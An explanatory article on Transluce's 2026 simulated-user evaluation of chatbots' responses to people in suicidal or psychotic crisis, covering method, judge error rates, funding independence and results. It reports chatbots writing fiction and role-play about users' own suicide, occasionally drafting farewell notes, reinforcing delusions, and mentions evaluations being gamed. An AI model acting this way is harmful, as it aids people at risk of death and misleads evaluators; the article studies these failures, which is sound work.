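# Chatbots and indirect suicide-related requests in Transluce's 2026 mental health evaluation

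## Indirect requests, suicide risk and how chatbots are trained to refuse

On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published tests of how chatbots respond to simulated users in a mental health crisis. The tests covered 77 model variants, each a model in one configuration. The newer variants almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but many still took on seemingly ordinary tasks, such as writing fiction that seemed to be about the user's own death, and some helped with farewell notes.

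Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a local service elsewhere through findahelpline.com.

In many of these conversations, the user's distress should have been apparent before the request. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task" (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*).

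### Explicit and indirect requests

Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's life, which range from a passing wish to be dead to a worked-out plan. Such thoughts are far more common than death by suicide. *Suicidal Behavior*, Moutier's entry in the MSD Manual for health professionals, cites estimates that in the United States in 2023, 12.8 million people seriously thought about suicide, 3.7 million made a plan, 1.5 million attempted it and 49,000 died. Most people who type such a thought into a chatbot will not die by suicide, but it is hard to tell from a single message which of them are in danger.

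A disclosure is a user's statement or hint that they are having suicidal thoughts. An explicit request directly asks for help with suicide or approval of it. An indirect request looks like an ordinary task but, given what the user has said, may aid their suicide or be a way to rehearse it.

If someone pleads with a chatbot for help to die, that message alone shows the danger. But someone might instead ask for help with a letter telling their family how much they love them. People write such letters before a military deployment or a serious operation, so the wording isn't alarming. If the person said a few lines earlier that they had lost all hope, the letter may be a goodbye, which can only be recognized by connecting the two statements.

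"Indirect" describes only the request. A user may have openly disclosed suicidal thoughts and still make an indirect request. The label also doesn't presume suicidal intent. Some people who ask for a story about suicide are novelists, some are grieving, and some are making sense of a crisis they survived years ago. A chatbot that treated all of them as being in immediate danger would misjudge many of them, so the problem has no easy fix.

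### Warning signs, and why people hide them

Death preparation means the practical steps a person takes before an expected death, such as writing farewell notes. Moutier classes preparatory acts as suicidal behavior, on the same spectrum as attempts. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a March 2026 workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the spectrum in more detail. It runs from a passive wish to be dead through active thoughts, planning and intent to preparation, and then to an attempt.

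Clinicians also consider some of these steps overt warning signs. Moutier lists suddenly writing or changing a will among the explicit warnings that relatives and doctors may overlook, alongside talking openly about a plan, and classes remarks about having nothing to live for as subtler. A chatbot, however, may receive only a request to draft a will, with no language about suicide in it.

Preparation is not a reliable predictor of suicide. Only about one in six people who die by suicide leave a note, according to Moutier, so the absence of a note is not reassuring. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. People also move toward crisis and back again, sometimes within a single conversation. A warning sign is a reason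 to ask further questions, and there may be little time to ask them because the period of acute risk generally lasts hours or days.

Many people never state their intent, and some of what they do say is indirect by nature. Saltz and Leibowicz draw on the interpersonal theory of suicide, in which the desire to die can arise when a person feels both that they are a burden and that they do not belong. People voice those feelings without mentioning death. Others conceal their thoughts on purpose, often with reason. Some who have lived through a crisis avoid helplines because they fear that a call could lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. Much of the remaining concealment comes from shame.

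Trained professionals also miss signs of suicide risk. Moutier writes that in most suicides, the person had contact with some part of the health system while at acute risk, and nobody there detected the risk. In one study that Moutier cites, about 83% of people who died by suicide had seen a physician in the months to a year before their death, but about 24% had a mental health diagnosis in the month before they died. It would be odd to expect chatbots to detect every case when hospitals do not, although people sometimes tell chatbots things they never tell a clinician.

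Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, who were looking after her, her close friend and her therapist did not know how serious her thoughts had become. Months later, the friend found a long record of conversations on Rottenberg's laptop in which she had confided in ChatGPT, as Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts. The chatbot had recommended professional help and the 988 line, but it had also helped with the note she left for her parents. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the record for NPR, observed that the chatbot was responding to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind.

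Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships with other people, and that she might be alive. This can't be checked. A writer for Speaking of Suicide (2025), who skillfully hid suicidal thoughts long before AI, thinks it unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy, since people have always confided such thoughts to diaries, unsent letters and prayers. That seems right, but it doesn't account for the chatbot's help with the suicide note, which a diary could not have given.

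### How developers train a chatbot to help and to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model's calculations depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first tune these by having the model predict the next fragment across a huge amount of text and adjusting the parameters when its predictions are wrong.

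The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations that show how a good assistant responds. Then the model writes several replies to the same message, and human raters, or other models following written guidelines, judge which is best. Further training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Because raters mostly favor replies that do what the user asked and do it well, this stage gives the model a strong tendency to go ahead with the task.

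Refusal training uses much the same method. Developers collect requests they have marked as harmful and reward the model for declining them. They usually also include harmless requests that sound dangerous and reward the model for helping with those, because it should still answer a nurse's question about overdose symptoms.

Explicit requests about suicide closely resemble the examples used to train a chatbot to refuse. That training carries over poorly to indirect requests, partly because they look much more like the many letters and stories the chatbot was rewarded for writing, and the reason for caution lies elsewhere in the conversation. Developers can also act outside the model. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish the model layer from the product layer, where a company designs features such as crisis line referrals, and from the policy layer, where it decides what should happen when a conversation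 looks dangerous.

A disclosure may have less effect on the model's replies as a conversation gets longer. The app normally sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message, up to a size limit, so a disclosure from twenty messages ago is usually still in the input. But the next reply also depends on everything both sides have written since, including the model's own replies. If the model has spent a dozen turns writing a story, the most likely continuation is more of that story. A disclosure made in a separate conversation may not be in the input unless the app has a feature that carries it over.

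A test that grades one answer to one question cannot show how a model handles risk that builds over a conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and has described work to make them more reliable in those conversations and across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announced updates for cases where risk emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues. That same month, the Seattle company Mpathic tested six major models using clinician-led benchmarks. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

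### How many people confide in chatbots

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 the service had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Michigan Public multiplies the two numbers to get about 1.35 million people a week. This estimate is rough because the numbers date from different months. It also counts only explicit indicators, so it may well miss people who hint at their intent or show it only through the tasks they ask for.

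Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary a good deal with the question and with who is asked. Pew Research Center found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Pew also reported that the share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and older (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The health policy organization KFF asked a broader question at about the same time, and 16% of adults said they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, according to the polling firm SSRS.

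The figures are higher among people who already use generative AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adult users had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as had almost half of users in severe psychological distress. This is probably the most informative survey result about suicide risk, because it suggests that the people using chatbots this way are disproportionately those who are struggling most.

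In November 2025 RAND, a policy research organization, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier and about level with the 19.8% who had received professional counseling. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told no one. Parents and doctors therefore often don't know these conversations exist, though hiding chatbot use is different from hiding suicidal thoughts.

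In England, by contrast, Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reported that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used AI chatbots for mental health support, by their own account, and that nearly all of those who did were also getting help elsewhere. Wording may explain part of the gap, since a teenager who asks a chatbot what to do after a bad day at school would count in the American survey but might not think of that as mental health support. Even so, the English result is a reason not to assume that most young people in distress now rely on a chatbot alone. Around two-thirds of the English students who did use one for support still wanted more support than they had.

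### The lawsuits

Several families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies over the deaths of relatives who had discussed suicide with AI systems, and Florida has filed its own suit against OpenAI, Axios reports. The families allege that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death of a 16-year-old in California whose parents had sued the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to notice when a user could be in danger, even when the hints are indirect or build up gradually. Google told Axios that its Gemini models continue to improve, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that evaluations like Transluce's help show where its safeguards work and where they could be better.

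## How Transluce simulated and scored the conversations

Researchers can't ethically expose a person in crisis to a chatbot to see whether it does harm, and they can rarely read the conversations that people in crisis have on their own. Transluce had language models play these people instead, which also let the researchers test every chatbot with the same fictional person. But the results depend on how lifelike the fictional people are and how accurately software can score what happens to them.

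### The simulated users and the chatbots

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person described in a written profile. Transluce created 157 of them to represent people with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them to be difficult edge cases.

The simulated user sends a message, the chatbot replies, and the simulated user responds in character. When the conversation ends, automated judges, which are also language models, read the transcript and mark whether a defined behavior occurred.

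Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations containing over a million messages, so the average conversation had about 20 messages, roughly half of them from the chatbot. If the conversations were spread evenly, each of the 77 model variants would have had about 650, or four with each simulated user. Repeating conversations is useful because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Twenty messages are enough for someone to mention despair early on and ask for a letter later. But some people talk to a chatbot for weeks, and a test of this length can't show whether the chatbot's safeguards would still work after that long.

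The variants date from May 2024 to July 2026 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One model can account for several variants, for example if it is available both in a consumer app and through an API, the developer interface, which lacks the app's added features. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access so that it could compare the app and API versions.

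Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were by then available only through the API. Transluce notes that they may have behaved differently inside the apps, where most people used them. The API results can therefore be used to compare old and new models, but they don't show how safe the older apps were.

Repeating the same profiles makes comparisons between models much fairer than using real conversations, which never repeat. But the simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes, so two models that start with the same person may be having quite different conversations five messages later. A model that gets the person talking about a friend may never receive the request for a story. The measured rate therefore combines how often a request comes up with how often the model carries it out. This makes it a reasonable measure of how conversations turn out, but a less informative measure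 of how a model handles a particular request.

### The 14 behaviors

*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide by the engineering team at Anthropic, one of the tested companies, describes a safety evaluation as essentially a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Clinicians can say what the right thing is when a user pleads for help to die, but they may not agree when the request is for a short story whose main character resembles the user.

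Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define and validate the behaviors that the judges would look for. The experts came from organizations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line. If one behavior is helping the user connect with human support, for example, the people defining it have to decide whether a phone number is enough or the chatbot must also encourage the person to call. Because the judges apply the definition they are given, a different decision would change the rate for every model.

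Seven of the 14 behaviors count as clinically validated, meaning their effect on people in crisis is well understood. The other seven are exploratory. Transluce identified them during the evaluation, and their effects are less clear. One of them, which Transluce calls a gray-area behavior, is creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide. Some of the 14 behaviors are desirable, such as connecting the user with human support, so a high rate isn't always bad.

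Even a perfect judge could not determine whether a gray-area behavior is harmful. An exact count of how often a model wrote such a story would not show whether the story made anyone's crisis worse. Finding that out would take research with people, and the answer might differ from one person to the next. A high rate of gray-area behavior is a reason to do that research and to be careful in the meantime, but it would be a mistake to add that rate to the rate of endorsing suicide and call the total a harm score.

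### What real conversations contributed

According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like the people who talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

This is an advantage over inventing users from scratch, but the patterns came from only two of the eight developers. People may write differently to a chatbot built into a social media app, for instance. Patterns across many users also show little about how any one person's conversation unfolds. A simulation could match the typical message length and mix of topics and still have simulated users disclose their thoughts at moments when hardly anyone would.

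A company also has to find the relevant chats before it can describe them. OpenAI cautioned that conversations with signs of a mental health emergency are rare and hard to detect and measure, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. People who hide their intentions are presumably the hardest to find, so the patterns probably describe people who hint at their distress less accurately than people who talk about it openly, which is a serious gap in a study of indirect requests.

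Unrealistic simulated users could bias the results in either direction. Language models tend to write clearly and stay on topic, and a person in crisis may do neither. If simulated users make their distress plainer than real people do, the study will underestimate how often chatbots miss the danger. If they keep pressing a request after a real person would have stopped, the study will overestimate how often chatbots give in.

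Some researchers use real transcripts instead of simulated users. They replay conversations from people who say a chatbot harmed them and record how other models respond. The distress in these conversations is real, but the few people who volunteer them may not be typical, and those people can't react to the other models' replies. Simulation and replay have different weaknesses, so a finding that appeared in both would be more convincing.

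There is anecdotal evidence that the gray-area behavior happens outside simulations. Schwettmann told Axios that during the research, a friend shared fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide.

### How errors by the judges affect the results

Transluce used human labeling, automated diagnostics and anonymized data about real traffic to check its simulated users and judges. Human labeling is the most direct check on a judge. People mark the same behaviors as the judge in a sample of transcripts, and researchers compare the results to measure, for each behavior, what share of true cases the judge catches and what share of other conversations it wrongly flags. Automated diagnostics can cover far more conversations than people can read, but they detect only problems someone has thought to look for.

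A judge's detection rate and false positive rate both matter, but the false positive rate matters most when the behavior is rare. The table shows what a judge would report for 10,000 conversations if it caught 98% of true cases and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration and are not Transluce's.

| True rate | True cases | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
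|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 294 | 4.9% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 5,880 | 120 | 60.0% |

When the true rate is 60%, the judge misses 120 cases and wrongly flags 120 conversations, so the errors cancel out. When the true rate is 2%, the judge misses four cases but wrongly flags 294 of the 9,800 conversations without the behavior. The reported rate is then more than double the true rate, and six in ten flags are wrong.

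If *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of true cases caught and *f* the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, then:

reported rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With a reported rate of 4.9%, this gives 0.019 / 0.95, or 2%, as it should. But the correction needs a precise value of *f*. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% instead of 3%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 1%. It would be hard to tell 3% from 4% by labeling a few hundred transcripts.

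The errors also make progress look smaller. With the original hypothetical judge, a model whose true rate fell from 4% to 2% would appear to improve only from 6.8% to 4.9%.

Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. A rate this close to zero means that the judge raised very few false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of conversations would have reported a rate of about 3% even for a perfect model. The judge could still have missed cases. If it failed to recognize some subtle form of the behavior, the reported rate would stay near zero however common that form was. Reviewers would not find these cases by checking only the flagged conversations, so they also need to read a random sample of the others.

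Chance also makes the measured rates uncertain. If a variant never showed a behavior in 650 independent conversations, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.5%. Conversations with the same simulated user aren't fully independent, so the real margin of error is wider.

### How VERA-MH checked its judge

VERA-MH, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, is another automated test that scores chatbot safety in simulated conversations. Its first version covers only suicide risk. One language model plays users whose level of risk is set in advance, so the researchers know how much danger the chatbot should have recognized. A second model scores the chatbot against a list of safe and unsafe behaviors written by practicing clinicians and academic experts.

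To validate the test, licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations using the same scoring guide as the judge. The researchers first measured how well the clinicians agreed with one another, which limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them. The clinicians were fairly consistent, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as they agreed with each other.

The researchers corrected these measures for chance agreement. Otherwise, a judge could score very well on a rare behavior without ever detecting it. If the behavior occurs in 2% of conversations, a judge that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, but its agreement with the clinicians after correction is zero.

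The clinicians also generally found the simulated users realistic, which is encouraging, but a conversation can seem realistic to an expert without showing what a real person would have done next. A test based on real patterns of use, like Transluce's, provides better evidence of what real people would do, at least for those whose chats the companies could identify.

SIM-VAIL, a third simulation test, also had clinicians annotate conversations. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, includes the clinicians' full instructions and describes their professional backgrounds, which helps readers weigh their judgments.

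These results show that automated judges can score mental health conversations about as well as clinicians do, but Transluce's judges may not be as accurate, because a judge's accuracy depends on the behavior it scores and how that behavior is defined. It is probably easier to recognize that a chatbot failed to ask about safety than to decide whether a story is about the user. VERA-MH's developers also warn that their test measures performance under specific conditions and should not replace human oversight or serve as a certification.

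### Why the rates don't apply to ordinary users

All of Transluce's simulated users were in crisis, and many were designed to be hard cases. Only a small fraction of 1% of ChatGPT's real users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and OpenAI estimates that an even smaller share, 0.07%, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to EMARKETER. If a chatbot shows some behavior in 10% of the simulated conversations, it would be badly wrong to conclude that 10% of its users encounter it. The 10% figure can't be applied to users in crisis either, because the 157 profiles were not chosen to represent that group.

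Transluce presents the simulations as a way to detect and predict risks and to compare models. Hard cases suit those purposes because easy ones would reveal few failures and little difference between good models.

Comparisons still depend on the mix of cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Model A fails in 30% of hard cases and 1% of ordinary ones, while Model B fails in 20% of hard cases and 3% of ordinary ones. If 70% of the test cases are hard, Model A fails 21.3% of the time and Model B 14.9%, so B looks safer. If only 2% of real conversations are hard, A fails in about 1.6% of them and B in 3.3%, so A is safer for the public as a whole. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of cases. A large gap that appears for nearly every simulated user is much less likely to depend on the mix.

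### Independence from the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied data for a test of their own products, and both, along with Google DeepMind, provided special access. This gave the companies some influence over the study, if only because a company that scans its own chats controls what outsiders learn about those chats. Transluce has published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three companies.

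According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The policy prohibits funding that gives the funder editorial control. It also bars people who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. As of November 2026, Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation.

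Even so, more than a third of Transluce's income came from employees of two companies whose models it tests. The results show no obvious favoritism, and older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reinforced delusions at high rates. But criticism of older models probably harms a company less than criticism of those it sells now.

Transluce also published a disclosure about itself based on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI systems that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. The standard covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025); staff at METR, another nonprofit evaluator, contributed to it. Transluce states on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum.

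Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is too weak. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It leaves out past consulting and pending job offers, whereas the journal *PNAS* considers interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's examples include this study. One coauthor had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the safety documentation for GPT-4o, which Transluce evaluated.

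That doesn't show that anyone slanted the results, and GPT-4o did poorly in them. The criticism of the question is still sound, because readers can only judge whether a past connection matters if they know about it. A standard for independence should require evaluators to disclose such connections.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues more broadly that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would accept such an arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge how the arrangement looks, but it can't show whether a particular measurement is wrong.

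Bak-Coleman also worries that evaluators may go easy on a company because they want future access. Transluce now has such an interest, since in November 2026 it announced a six-week project inside OpenAI to review the company's own tests for problems such as deception, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will not pay Transluce but will cover computing costs, approve the staff and decide on requests for further access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of non-public information. These terms don't apply to the mental health evaluation, but they show how much an evaluator can depend on a company's cooperation.

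### What Transluce released

The data is probably the best answer to doubts about independence, because other researchers can check it without trusting Transluce. The SimMH-Chat dataset contains more than 50,000 transcripts, over a million judging results, the user profiles, and the definitions that the judges applied. Clinicians could relabel a sample to estimate the judges' errors. Researchers could also recalculate the rates for a different mix of simulated users, or exclude profiles that seem unrealistic. A second dataset, MHUsage, describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, in a form that protects their privacy.

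Outsiders can't read the original chats to check whether the companies' summaries were fair, and privacy is a good reason not to let them.

Publishing the profiles and definitions also makes the test easier to game. Developers could train their models on them, and a later improvement might then reflect familiarity with the test more than safer behavior. According to Anthropic's guide, researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lets the nonprofit withhold some material so it can later check whether a problem has gone away.

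The same policy lets Transluce decide case by case whether to warn developers before publishing findings about mental health. Early notice could help developers fix problems faster, while immediate publication could help people choose a safer chatbot. Axios reports that Transluce plans to open-source its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. Other researchers could then write new profiles that no developer has trained on.

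## Which requests the models carried out

In Transluce's tests, recent chatbots responded far better than older ones to users who were plainly in crisis. Many of the remaining problems arose when the user asked the chatbot to write something.

### What improved

Transluce found almost no instances in which recent models endorsed suicide or helped someone carry it out. It also reports a few remaining instances of help with farewell notes, so it appears to count that help separately. The near-zero rate therefore doesn't mean that the models never helped anyone prepare for death.

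Recent models also did significantly more to connect users with human support. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that ChatGPT has become more consistent in pointing users toward friends, family and outside services. According to the same article, Chinese models did worse on this measure and reinforced delusions more often.

Referrals are still far from reliable. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but likely to leave out referrals to resources. This is consistent with Transluce's result, which compares newer models with older ones, because a chatbot can refer users much more often than its predecessor did and still frequently fail to.

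Transluce's announcement gives its most precise figures for delusions and mania. The newest models reinforced them in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Because the newest models still differ so much from one another, the choice of chatbot matters a good deal for someone with psychosis.

These percentages can't substitute for the suicide results, because agreeing with a false belief and writing a goodbye letter are different failures, and a developer could fix one without affecting the other. Transluce publishes a full table of rates in its interactive report, but its announcement describes the main suicide-related results in words, such as "almost no instances."

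Transluce obtained these results through the API, but they are still relevant to the consumer apps. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their resource banners, which show crisis-line details.

### Fiction about the user's own suicide

Some users ask for a story or scene about suicide with details that suggest the main character is the user. For example, the character might have the user's job or have just gone through the same divorce. Transluce found that recent models still write such pieces, and it counts this as a gray-area behavior.

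According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people make a serious attempt only if they wish to die and have also lost some of their fear of death, and repeatedly imagining their own death may reduce that fear. It is unknown whether a chatbot's story has this effect on people in crisis. The possibility deserves attention because a chatbot can keep revising the same scene for as long as the user asks, which few human readers or writing partners would do.

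A story can also mislead a user about how other people would respond. Axios reports that the fiction Claude had been writing for Schwettmann's friend included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. People who feel that they are a burden may believe that others would be better off without them. A chatbot can't know how a particular friend would respond, but a fluent scene can make its guess convincing. The friend showed Schwettmann the fiction, so she had a chance to respond herself, but someone hiding their thoughts probably wouldn't have shared it.

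Writing about a painful experience also helps some people, so it is hard to say whether a chatbot should help with such writing at all. The answer may depend on the story, since one in which the character reaches a friend and survives the night could have a very different effect from one that presents death as a relief. A single rate for "creative writing about suicide" would combine both kinds of story unless the definition separated them.

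Transluce cautiously writes that details "suggest" the writing "may" be about the user. In the tests, such a suspicion was likely to be correct because every simulated user was in crisis. A chatbot would have less reason to assume that a member of the public was in crisis.

### Role-play about suicide

In role-play, the user and the chatbot speak as characters and make up a scene together. The user may play themselves, or the chatbot may play someone the user knows. Transluce groups role-play about suicide with creative writing among the less clear-cut behaviors that newer models still sometimes handle poorly.

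Role-play could affect a person in crisis more strongly than a story, because they take part in the scene instead of reading it. It can also be hard to tell whether a line expresses the character's despair or the user's own. Unlike most stories, a role-play can continue for as long as the user keeps replying.

A person could use role-play to practice telling a parent or doctor about suicidal thoughts, which might make the real conversation easier, so the format isn't harmful in itself. A sensible definition of the behavior would have to distinguish a scene about asking for help from one about dying.

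The Washington Post's *Chatbots got safer but will still role-play self-harm with users* reports that chatbots will help users role-play or write stories about their own suicide or death. Jordan News writes that the models frequently agree to both, and often treat the request as just a writing task. It doesn't give separate rates for role-play and fiction, so it's unclear from its account which was more common. It also describes the requests as clearly personal, a stronger claim than Transluce's.

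### Farewell notes and other preparation

Someone who asks for help with a farewell note usually wants to explain themselves to the people they love, or to comfort them. Clinicians take such a note seriously because the person may have moved from thinking about death to preparing for it. A chatbot can write the note in seconds, while writing it alone might have taken the person hours, during which they could have hesitated or called someone.

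Transluce reports "few remaining instances" of practical help with death preparation, which it calls instrumental support, and gives farewell notes to loved ones as its example. Its announcement discusses this help among the remaining behaviors of concern and uses the term "gray area" only for the creative writing. Axios treats practical death preparation as harmful.

That distinction seems right, because a user who asks for a story about suicide may be trying to express pain or understand it. When someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts asks for a farewell note, there are far fewer innocent explanations, and the user can use the note as soon as the chatbot writes it.

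Death preparation also includes practical arrangements such as making a will or finding a home for a pet. Requests for help with these are harder to judge on their own, because most people who make a will are being responsible. A chatbot that questioned everyone's motives would be insulting and not very useful. Such a request becomes concerning when it follows a disclosure, or when someone suddenly wants to settle everything that evening.

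Transluce's example doesn't show how often the models helped with these other arrangements. The models may have complied more often than they did for notes, because the requests look more ordinary, or the simulated users may rarely have made them. Calculating a figure for wills would require finding those requests in the released transcripts.

### How common the help was

Transluce describes the models as generally willing to write fiction about suicide, but it reports only a few instances of help with preparation. According to Axios, the study showed that most models were too ready to help when users wanted fiction about suicide, a goodbye note or something similar. Transluce's account doesn't support the broader conclusion that most chatbots routinely write farewell notes.

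Both accounts could still be accurate, because Axios counts models and Transluce counts instances. Suppose that 50 recent variants had 650 conversations each, and 40 of them helped with a farewell note once. Most of the variants would have helped at least once, but only about one conversation in 800 would have included that help.

A count of instances also doesn't show how often a model agreed when someone asked. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for one model.

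| Request | Conversations | Users who asked | Times the model helped | Share of conversations | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction about the user's suicide | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 24% | 80% |
| Farewell note | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% |

This model helps with a farewell note in only 1% of conversations, but it agrees half the time when a user asks for one. A low rate across all conversations may therefore mean that the model usually declines, or only that few users asked. Researchers could tell which by counting the requests in Transluce's transcripts. They would need to count carefully, since a user may hint at wanting a note without asking for one.

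Accounts also differ on how visible the user's distress was. On its website, Axios wrote that models helped even when distress "should have been apparent." In its newsletter the same day, Axios (2026) wrote that the distress "was apparent," which suggests that it was plain rather than something a careful reader would have worked out. Transluce's description of the fiction is weaker than either, so the newsletter's wording is probably too strong to summarize all these conversations.

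The evidence on fiction describes fairly well what recent models will do, but it doesn't establish that the behavior is harmful. The clinical concern is much clearer for farewell notes, but models rarely helped with them. A headline that covers both with "chatbots help with suicide-related tasks" exaggerates how dangerous the fiction has been shown to be and how often models helped with the notes.

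Failures that occur in "few instances" in a test can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. An estimated 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT. If one in a thousand of them asked for help with a farewell note, and the chatbot agreed one time in a hundred, it would help with about 14 notes a week. Both fractions are guesses. Schwettmann told Axios that there will always be failures, and that the way to deal with them is to anticipate them rather than wait for a perfect model.

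### Replies that urge support and still supply the material

Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviors increasingly appear in the same response. A model may tell the user to seek support and then provide a suicide-related story, help with preparing for death, or a narrative that encourages a delusion.

These mixed replies help explain how Transluce could find that models made more referrals but still wrote the fiction. A judge can mark the same conversation both for connecting the user with human support and for gray-area writing. To use invented figures, if a model connected users with human support in 80% of conversations and produced gray-area writing in 60%, at least 40% of its conversations contained both. A reader who saw only the 80% figure would think the model handled those conversations well.

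According to Axios, a mixed reply is an improvement because older systems were more likely to produce the harmful content with no safety-oriented response. The added lines can tell users about 988 if they had never heard of it, and some users may call. Even one sentence of concern might matter to someone who has told nobody else.

A user who wanted a farewell note can still skip the crisis line details and copy the rest. The reply also sends conflicting signals, because it refers the user to crisis help but writes the note as if the request were routine. Axios concludes that a hotline or an expression of concern doesn't solve the problem on its own. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, says in NPR's report on Rottenberg that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

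Referral rates alone are therefore a poor measure of progress. A developer could raise its rate by adding the same two sentences to every reply that mentions suicide, without changing the rest of the reply. Evaluations would be more informative if they reported how often a model supplied the requested material, and how often it did so with and without a referral.

### When a crisis becomes a writing task

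Transluce observes that many of the remaining concerning behaviors occur when a model treats the user's situation as a "practical task to facilitate." Both the fiction and the farewell notes fit this description.

If a user writes only that they can't see a way forward, almost any relevant reply has to address the person, because they haven't asked for anything to be written. If they also ask for a letter to their sister, the reply can be about the letter instead. A model can give the letter a suitable tone and length, and perhaps include a shared memory, without ever responding to the hopelessness. It may even use the hopelessness, which should have prompted concern, to make the letter more moving.

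The same thing can happen with delusions. A user who believes they have made a world-changing discovery might ask for help announcing it. If the model just writes a persuasive announcement, its response supports the belief without ever stating that it is true.

The pattern Transluce observed in the conversations doesn't establish why the models behaved this way. A model may have missed the connection between the disclosure and the request, as Schwettmann's remark about poor detection suggests. Or it may have detected the risk and helped anyway because its training favored completing the task.

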